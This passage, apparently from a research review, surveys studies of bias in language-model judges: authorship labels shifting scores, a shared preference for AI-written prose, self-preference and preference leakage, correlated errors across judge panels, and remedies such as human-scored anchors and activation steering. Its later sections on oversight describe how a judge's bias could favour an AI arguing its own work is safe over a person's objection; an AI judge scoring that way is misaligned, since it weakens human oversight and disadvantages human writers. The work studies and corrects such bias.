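In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, researchers told judges that an item was either their own work or another model's. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each put together sets of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200. The models then scored these sets without labels, from 1 to 7, on qualities such as originality and coherence. For each judge, the researchers formed 40 pairs, matching one of its own sets with another model's set that it had scored almost equally, and some sets appeared in more than one pair. The judge then scored each set twice more, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model".

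| Set chosen by | Labelled the judge's own | Labelled another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed scores by about 0.43 points, while the true author made no detectable difference. Familiar wording can't explain the label's effect, because the judge read the same text under both labels. Compared with no label, six of the ten judges raised their scores for work labeled as their own and lowered them for work labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for work labeled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labeled as another model's.

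But an "own" label doesn't always help. When the same judges scored research proposals out of 10, the label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. In the study by Germani and Spitale, three of the four models agreed slightly less with statements they had supposedly written. Those labels also gave the model's name and country, such as "Deepseek Reasoner, a LLM from China", so the models may also have been reacting to the name or country.

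### When the label comes with an answer

Labels can also affect whether a model changes its answer. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions, then asked again after telling them how others had answered. For example, they might tell a model that nine domain experts had all answered "no". They gave no reasoning for the added answer, which was as likely to be wrong as right. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when all nine sources had given it.

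| Questions | Nine experts | Nine other AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Some of these answers would have been wrong anyway, since the models got 10–12% of the reading questions wrong without seeing anyone else's answer. Compared with that baseline, the nine AI models had little influence on the reading questions, while the nine experts had a lot.

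Expertise mattered more than being human, since nine "friends" had about as much influence as nine AI models. In another test, an AI and a person, who was either an expert or a friend, gave opposite answers. Models rarely changed their answer, but when they did, they sided with the human expert 81–95% of the time, depending on the type of question, and with the friend only 28–40% of the time. A credible label might therefore outweigh a preference for AI prose, but the experiment can't confirm this because it included no prose.

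A model's trust ratings for a source may not match how much it relies on that source. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) had eight models from 2024 or earlier rate their trust in human experts and algorithms from 1 to 100. All eight rated the experts higher, by 5 to 31 points on average. The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the real outcomes, and asked them to bet on one. Each was the better predictor in half of the trials, but the models bet on the algorithm more often, including 69.9% of the time for predictions of students' performance.

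### Small averages, large exceptions

Popov tested whether a filename alone could act as a label. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored the writing in four of Popov's own texts from 0 to 10. The filename was either plain or included "from Sergey" (Popov's first name), "from Chen" or the name of an AI model. Each judge scored every combination of text and filename 152 times. The table shows the average change in score compared with the plain filename, calculated from Popov's results.

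| Judge | "From Sergey" | "From Chen" | AI names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.09 | +0.03 | −0.16 |

Claude gave higher scores to files with any name than to the plain file, and scored "Sergey" and the AI names equally on average. Popov concludes that Claude preferred AI labels to human ones, but bases this on a comparison that averages the "Sergey" file with the plain one.

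These averages hide larger effects on individual texts. Compared with a rival's name, "from Claude" raised Claude's score for an economics exam answer by 0.75 points. It lowered the scores for a book extract by 0.56, an article on chess by 0.49 and a teaching assignment by 0.09. Together these almost cancel:

(0.75 − 0.56 − 0.49 − 0.09) / 4 = −0.10

Four texts is a small sample, so Popov repeated the test with 90 AI-written texts. This time all three judges scored files with AI names 0.11 to 0.13 points lower than files with human names. The effects still depended on the text. For Claude, about 82% of the variation due to labels was specific to particular texts, compared with 36–37% for the other two judges.

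The label's effect also depends on how the judge receives the file. In a small check on the exam answer, the label "from Claude" raised the score Claude gave by 0.69 points when Popov sent the filename and text through an outside service. In Claude's own software, the label made almost no difference when the text was in the prompt, and lowered the score by 0.28 points when Claude opened an uploaded file.

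### Why the results differ so much

Much of the gap between 34 points and less than one probably comes from the format. Haverals and Martin had models choose between two passages, while Germani and Spitale had them rate single statements. Suppose a model would rate one passage 7.1 out of 10 and another 7.0, and a human label adds 0.2. Moving the label from the stronger passage to the weaker one hardly changes the ratings, but it reverses the choice. The models in Haverals and Martin's study had no overall preference without labels, so many of their choices may have been this close. Swapping the labels also doubles the effect, because one passage loses the human label and the other gains it. In Germani and Spitale's study, average agreement was already above 90% without a label, which left little room for a label to raise it.

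The effect of labels also depends on the question the model is asked. The health study and the fallacy study both tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a difference between model generations can't explain why labels had a clearer effect in the health study. A reader who can't check a medical claim has some reason to consider who made it, whereas an argument's logic is the same whoever wrote it. But the exercise without the letter *e* shows that labels can also affect models' judgments when the text contains everything needed to judge it.

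The wording of the label matters because some labels give more information about the writer than others. "A person" gives very little, while "a domain expert" suggests reliability and "a person from China" may suggest a particular viewpoint.

It is hard to tell whether newer models are less sensitive to labels. The newest models, those in the filename study, had small average shifts, but their task differed from those in the other studies. In Haverals and Martin's study, GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most affected and Llama 4 Maverick the least. This could be because Llama 4 Maverick is newer, but it could equally be because of other differences between the two models.

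Sun and colleagues, like Haverals and Martin, suggest that models pick up people's bias toward human authors when developers train them on human preferences. This is plausible for health answers and literature, but it doesn't explain why the models in the fallacy study showed so little bias when people showed a lot.

### What hiding the author leaves in place

Even without a label saying who wrote a text, the prose itself may still sway a model. The models that preferred AI-written product descriptions, for example, were not shown labels.

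Popov's second experiment lets us compare the two effects directly on a judge's own text. The first column shows how much higher a judge scored text by its own model family when the filename was plain, after adjusting for the judge's strictness and the writer's general quality. The second shows how much the score for that text rose when the filename named the judge's own family instead of a rival.

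| Judge | Own text, no label | Own label instead of a rival's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 |

For all three judges, the text mattered more than the name. For Gemini, renaming the files would remove the name's 0.16-point effect but leave the text's 0.55-point effect. Popov points out that hidden watermarks, favourite words and prose rhythm are harder to remove than a filename, and a model may react to them even if it can't identify the author.

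Hiding authorship can help AI-written text, because a true AI label often counts against it. In Haverals and Martin's experiment with 14 AI writers, models chose the AI passage 39.9% of the time when the labels were true and 54.5% when there were none. Removing labels to make a comparison fair may therefore disadvantage people who write without AI, unless the AI text was better.

A press release from the science news service idw about Germani and Spitale's study suggests asking a model the same question twice, once with the source named and once without. If the answer changes, the label probably had an effect. An unchanged answer doesn't rule out a preference for AI prose, because the prose is the same both times.

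## What does this do to evaluation by models, and can it be corrected?

A preference for AI prose could damage *model-graded evaluation*, the use of models as judges to test or train AI systems. A judge might score a text too highly because of its AI prose, which would distort comparisons. It might also miss an error that it would have caught in a person's wording, and so let through a false claim or a faulty program.

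Several experiments show overscoring, but the evidence on missed errors is much thinner. Judges pass their own faulty programs too often, but they may just be missing the same bugs again. In the rewording experiment described earlier, models believed a false answer about equally often in human and AI wording, but they were answering questions, not looking for errors. A direct test would plant the same error in a person's report and in an AI rewording of it, then count how often a judge finds it in each version.

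### Stories with perfect marks

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared a judge, Llama 3.3 70B, with 115 human readers on 200 short stories. Half came from a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts. Five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the other half in response to different prompts from the same forum. The judge had written none of them. Both the judge and the readers scored the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without knowing who had written them. The table shows some of the average scores.

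| Quality | People, human stories | People, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

People saw a significant difference on only two of the 11 qualities, authenticity and elaboration, and rated the AI stories higher on both. The judge scored the AI stories significantly higher on all 11, and on six of them it gave every AI story a perfect 5.

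Some of this is leniency toward everyone. On overall creativity, the judge gave human stories 4.90, so its gap between the two groups (0.10) was no larger than people's (0.11). The judge's extra preference shows up elsewhere. For novelty, it is:

(4.90 − 4.20) − (3.18 − 3.03) = 0.55

The extra preference averages about a quarter of a point across all 11 qualities. It might be larger on a scale with more room at the top, since a judge that already gives human stories 4.90 can't score AI stories much higher.

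However, many participants in the human baseline may have read the human-written stories in an AI translation, which could have hidden a difference that readers of the originals would have noticed. Participants could read the stories in English or Italian, 105 of the 115 were native Italian speakers, and Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human-written stories into Italian. Each story also received only about two human ratings.

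Another problem is that uniform perfect scores can't show which of the five models writes best. The judge varied its scores for human stories, but its rankings had little relation to people's. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order, the agreement was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

### Summaries and résumés

*Blind to the Human Touch*, the summary study mentioned earlier, used nine small models as judges. They compared human-written and AI-written summaries, each about 100 words long, of 562 articles. A summary won only if the judge picked it in both orders. The researchers also scored, from 0 to 1, how much wording each AI summary shared with the human one. Ordinary AI summaries never scored above 0.55, so the researchers also had models rephrase the human summaries while keeping the longer phrases.

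With high overlap, the judges mostly chose by the order in which the summaries appeared, which is unsurprising because the two were nearly identical. At low overlap, all but the smallest judge showed a stronger preference for AI summaries, and even summaries by a model with only 1 billion parameters benefited. Overlap with a human reference is a traditional way to score summaries, so a system whose wording becomes less like a human's could score lower on that measure but higher with a model judge. But no people rated these summaries, and the AI versions may have been better.

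The hiring study by Xu and colleagues controls better for quality. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools were common and had models write a new opening summary for each from the rest of the résumé. Each judge then chose between the human summary and its own, without seeing the rest of the résumé.

Bias is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the judge picks its own version and how often it picks the human version. After statistical controls for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, the larger models had a bias of 67 to 82 points. A bias of 82 means the judge would pick its own version 91% of the time and the human version 9%. Mistral 7B had a bias of 28 points, and the smallest Llama model had none.

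Features like these are only rough proxies for quality, so Xu and colleagues also asked 18 people to compare summaries. The three model judges tested this way consistently picked their own version even where people had rated the human one better. The bias remained when the models only polished the human summary instead of writing a new one, though it was weaker for some.

Xu and colleagues call this self-preference, but their other results suggest that it is mostly a shared preference for AI prose. When the judges compared their own summaries with other models', the bias was much smaller and inconsistent. With the same controls, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own text by 12 to 15.5 points, Llama 3.3 70B showed little preference, and GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's text over its own. The judges never compared a human summary with another model's, so the study doesn't show exactly how much of the bias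 is shared.

To estimate the effect on hiring, the team simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each judge chose four out of ten résumés, five with human summaries and five with the judge's own summaries of the same candidates. Candidates with the judge's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. Candidates in a real applicant pool would differ more from one another, so the wording of their summaries would have less effect.

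### A test where AI wording earned nothing

In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) of Google DeepMind found no such preference in a judge that graded search results. They took 4,000 query-passage pairs that people had already graded for relevance, 1,000 at each of four levels. The passages came from a collection that predates modern AI writing tools. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote each passage, and Gemini 1.5 Pro graded both versions.

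The judge put slightly more of the rewritten passages in the lower levels. If it favoured AI wording, it should have given them higher grades.

The team then tested whole lists of search results. They ordered the passages from most to least relevant according to the human grades, then had the judge grade the originals and the rewrites. The resulting score, NDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant passages are near the top of the first ten results. On one set of queries, the originals scored 0.883 and the rewrites 0.868. On another, the originals scored 0.818 and the rewrites 0.825. Neither difference was statistically significant.

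This is good evidence against a general bias toward AI prose. The content stayed the same, the sample was large, and the writer and judge models came from the same family, which should have made a preference easier to find. But Balog and colleagues assumed, based on human checks from an earlier study, that rewriting didn't change each passage's relevance, and they tested only one judge on this question.

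The result differs from the others partly because the judge graded one passage at a time on a four-level scale. A preference too small to change a grade can still decide a forced choice between two texts. Another reason is that the judge graded relevance, which depends less on prose than the quality of a story or a résumé summary does. In the rewording experiment, GPT-3.5 likewise favoured AI text when rating its quality but not when rating how suitable it was for answering a question. A judge asked a narrow question about content may therefore be safer than one asked which text is better.

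Balog and colleagues did find a large bias of another kind. When a language model ranked search results, the judge overrated the ranking. The table shows scores for three ranking methods on one set of queries.

| Order of results | Human grades | Judge's grades |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Ideal order, according to people | 0.892 | 0.864 |

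Gemini's order scored higher than the ideal one on the judge's grades. AI prose can't be the reason, because all the passages here were the human-written originals. The ranking model and the judge both estimate relevance, and they will agree when they misjudge the same passages. Evaluation by models can therefore favour AI systems even when all the text is human-written.

### When the judge is related to the model it grades

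Developers often train a new model (the *student*) on answers written by a stronger one (the *teacher*), then use a strong model to judge the student. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named the risk in this arrangement *Preference Leakage*. If the teacher and the judge are the same model or related models, the student learns traits from the teacher that the judge scores highly.

To measure this, the team had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer 30,000 prompts each. They trained separate copies of a small Mistral model on each teacher's answers, did the same with a Qwen model, and had the teachers judge the copies against one another. The leakage score shows how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the two judges' average for that student. Suppose that GPT-4o gives its student 60% of the wins and Gemini gives the same student 40%. The average is 50%, so the excess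 is:

(60 − 50) / 50 = 20%

The score averages this figure over both judges and their students. It was 23.6% for the Mistral copies trained by GPT-4o and Gemini, and about zero for those trained by GPT-4o and Llama. The second result doesn't show that GPT-4o and Llama are fair judges, because the score compares the judges with each other, and two judges with the same bias would also score zero.

Leakage depended on how closely the teacher and the judge were related. The table gives the average scores for Mistral students in the GPT and Gemini comparison.

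| Relation between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had itself learned from the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

When asked to recognise their students' work, the judges did no better than guessing. But a simple classifier could tell which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the answers carried traces of their teachers. This is further evidence that a judge can favour a style without recognising where it comes from.

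### From scores to training, persuasion tests and oversight

An inflated score does the most harm when someone acts on it, as developers do when they train models on judges' verdicts. Li and colleagues tested a simple version of this by having GPT-4o and Gemini each pick the better of two existing answers, then training a student to favor that judge's picks. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when students imitated answers the teachers had written. So a judge can pass on its preferences through verdicts alone, although the effect was small in this experiment.

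Tutone and colleagues warn of a loop in which models train on judges' verdicts, later serve as judges themselves, and over many rounds drift toward a uniform style that people don't especially like. The steps are plausible, but this is a projection, because neither study ran such a loop. The leakage score would not detect the most worrying version, in which all judges push their students toward the same AI prose.

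A shared preference could also distort persuasion tests. A developer checking whether a new model is dangerously persuasive may use model readers because they are cheaper than human ones. If those readers give extra weight to AI prose, they will overestimate the new model's advantage over human persuaders. Anthropic's 2024 study showed that models' scores for arguments can correlate poorly with people's, but it did not show that the errors favoured AI, so this overestimate is a projection. A test that compares only AI persuaders would be less distorted, since they would all get roughly the same bonus.

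The same reasoning applies to oversight, when one model argues to another that its work is safe or correct. The judging model's preference for AI prose helps both sides when two AI debaters argue against each other, but only the AI when it argues against a person's written objection. A system that must reach a fixed pass mark also gets the full benefit, because no rival text gets the same bonus.

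*Jagged Judges* showed that AI arguments can make judges less accurate, which is already a problem for oversight. But its experiments included no human-written arguments, so they can't show that AI prose makes the problem worse. For now, there is better evidence for the concern that judges give way to persistent argument, whoever writes it.

### Why more judges don't cancel a shared preference

The scores above suggest that replacing a judge with one from another family corrects preference leakage. It does much less to correct a preference that models share across families. The Llama judge in the story study was unrelated to the five models it scored, and it still favoured their stories.

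Combining several judges runs into the same limit, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that human readers would give an AI-written essay and a human-written essay 60 out of 100 each. Five judges score both. All five add 20 points for AI prose, and one of them, which wrote the AI essay, adds another 5. The panel's average for the AI essay is:

(80 + 80 + 80 + 80 + 85) / 5 = 81

The human essay gets 60, so the panel is off by 21 points. The model that wrote the other essay would have been off by 25 if it had judged alone. The panel reduces the own-model bonus from 5 points to 1 but leaves the shared 20 points unchanged. With 50 judges, the error would still be 20.1 points. Removing the model that wrote the essay from the panel would reduce the error to exactly 20.

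The panel is much more accurate when comparing AI systems with each other. If a model outside the panel had written a second essay of the same quality, that essay would score 80, and the error in the comparison would be only 1 point. A mixed panel can therefore be suitable for ranking chatbots but not for comparing them with people.

Real judges do share many of their errors. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven families. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, or which explanation fits a story, and 100 people had labelled each item. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly:

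*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge's 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong on 9% of items. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

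These tasks didn't compare human and AI prose, so they show that models make the same mistakes, not that they share this preference. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) also found overlapping errors. Its ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and errors overlapped even more among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families did not by itself make judges' errors independent.

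One panel did seem to reduce the preference for AI prose substantially. Xu and colleagues chose two very small Llama models because they showed little of this bias, had them vote alongside each résumé judge, and took the majority verdict. GPT-4o's bias toward its own summaries over human ones fell from 82 points to 30, Llama 3.3 70B's from 79 to 23, and DeepSeek-V3's from 72 to 29.

But adding noise could produce much of the same gain. Suppose that two coin flips vote alongside a judge that picks the AI text 91% of the time. The coins outvote the judge whenever they both land against it, which happens a quarter of the time. The AI text then wins:

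0.91 × 0.75 + 0.09 × 0.25 = 70.5%

The coins reduce the bias from 82 points to 41 without adding any judgment. They would also lower a judge's accuracy from 90% to 70%. Small models aren't coins, but we can't tell from the fall in bias how much of it came from better judgment, so an employer would also need to check the panel's accuracy.

### Human-scored anchor items

People's judgments can correct a preference that all models share. The standard method is to have people score a sample of the items, often called *anchors*, and to measure how far the judge's scores differ from theirs. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a simple version of the correction:

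corrected average = judge's average − average of (judge's score − human score) on the anchors

If the panel above gave AI essays an average of 81 and scored the AI anchors 21 points higher than people did, the corrected average would be 60. The method works whatever caused the gap, whether style, familiar wording or recognition.

Correcting the bias requires separate anchors for human and AI texts. Suppose an evaluator mixes equal numbers of both. The panel scores the AI essays 21 points too high and the human ones correctly, so the average gap is 10.5. Subtracting this from every score lowers the AI essays from 81 to 70.5 and the human essays from 60 to 49.5. This corrects the overall average, but the AI essays keep their 21-point advantage.

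The correction can also require so many human ratings that it uses up most of the savings from having a model judge. If the gap between the judge's score and a person's has a standard deviation of 1 point across items on a five-point scale, 15 anchors each for human and AI texts would leave a standard error of about 0.37 points in the comparison between the two. With 100 each, it would be about 0.14. The extra preference in the story study averaged about a quarter of a point, which a comparison using 15 anchors of each kind could easily miss. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets 15 labelled items as the minimum for reporting corrected results, because corrections from very few labels can be worse than ignoring the judge.

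How much a judge adds to human ratings depends on how closely its scores track them. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of judges that rated AI's work on occupational tasks, reduced the average bias to 0.003 or less by recalibrating the scores against workers' ratings. However, a constant that ignored the judge did about as well. Combining the judge's scores with a small set of human ratings cut the uncertainty by 4% at best, equivalent to needing about 8 fewer human ratings out of 100. A judge that gives every AI story a 5 wouldn't reduce the number needed, because its scores don't distinguish better stories from worse ones.

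An evaluator with a limited budget for human labels can use them to correct the judge's scores or to score the test items directly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compares the two. Correction works better when the judge can cheaply score a very large number of items and its scores match human labels well enough. If they don't match well enough, the evaluator may be better off without the judge.

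### Changing the instructions, the reasoning or the text

Less demanding remedies try to prevent the bias before the judge scores the answers. Li and colleagues compared several by having GPT-4 judge pairs of answers that people had already judged. One answer in each pair came from a student model trained on GPT-4's output. *Error bias* is how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured the student's answer than the other one, so 0 is ideal.

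| Remedy | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Instruction to avoid the bias | 18.3 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the answers | 18.7 |
| Adjusting scores with a held-out set of examples | 7.3 |

Only the adjustment made a large difference, and it works on the same principle as anchors. Longer reasoning helped slightly, which fits the mixed results described earlier, but it makes each verdict slower and more expensive.

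Instructions worked better for some of the résumé judges. Xu and colleagues told them to focus on the content and not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written a summary. Llama's bias fell from 79 points to 30, but GPT-4o's fell only to 61 and DeepSeek's only from 72 to 60. Adding a sentence to the prompt is easy, so it is worth trying, but an evaluator can't assume it has worked.

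Rewriting texts into one style should help if style is the cause, and the reductions of 30% to 61% in self-preference reported earlier suggest that it often is. Separately, Li and colleagues had a Qwen model remove particular features from students' answers. In the comparison between GPT-4o's and Gemini's students, removing the original style reduced leakage from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the original formatting reduced it to 9.8%. Between Llama's and Gemini's students, removing the style reduced it only from 18.8% to 14.6%. Ordinary paraphrasing didn't help in the table above, so the gain depends on what the rewriting removes.

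To compare people with AI, the evaluator would have to run the human texts through a model too. An employer could have one model polish every applicant's summary before the judge reads it. That might remove much of the advantage of using AI, because the résumé judges strongly favoured summaries that they had only polished. Applicants would then not need to pay for a good model to compete. But the model could introduce errors into someone's work history, and the employer would have to check for them. The method makes no sense for stories, where the prose is part of what the judge should assess.

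### Changing the judge's internal activity

*Activation steering* changes how the judge processes the text without changing the text itself. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested it on Llama 3.1 8B as the model compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three other models decided which summary was better. As in the earlier experiment on authorship claims, they added an average difference in internal activity to the model's own activity, this time the difference between unbiased and biased verdicts. In another version, they trained the adjustment directly on examples.

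The table shows the share of verdicts that each method reversed when the judge didn't know who had written the summaries. A good method would reverse all the verdicts in the first column of figures and none in the other two.

| Method | Wrongly chose its own | Rightly chose its own | Rightly chose GPT-3.5's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering by average difference | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Steering by trained adjustment | 97% | 47% | 50% |
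| Further training of the judge | 49% | 11% | 8% |

Steering corrected nearly all the biased verdicts, but it also reversed many correct ones. The average-difference version reversed almost every verdict for Llama's own summary, right or wrong. It seems to have pushed the judge toward GPT-3.5's summary more than it made the judge fair.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common the biased verdicts are. Suppose that out of 100 verdicts, a judge wrongly chooses its own text 10 times, rightly chooses its own 50 times and rightly chooses the rival's 40 times. The trained adjustment would fix 9.7 of the errors but spoil 23.5 of the correct verdicts for its own text and 20 of those for the rival's, so accuracy would fall from 90% to about 56%. Further training of the judge would fix 4.9 errors and spoil 8.7 correct verdicts, for an accuracy of about 86%. In this example, the judge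 is most accurate without either correction.

Steering has also worked on other biases. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant cues to answers, such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. Such notes lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores by about 1.6 points on a ten-point scale. Subtracting the pattern corresponding to the cue from the model's internal activity brought its scores close to their level without the cue. The researchers present this as a way to test what causes a bias and say explicitly that it is not a remedy.

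Neither experiment targeted a shared preference for AI prose. Barzdukas and colleagues couldn't have detected one, since all the summaries were AI-written and other models decided which were better. To steer against this preference, researchers would first need examples where a judge preferred the AI text and people preferred the human text. Collecting those examples requires the same human ratings as anchor items, and anchors correct the average score without the risk, which steering carries, of making individual verdicts worse.
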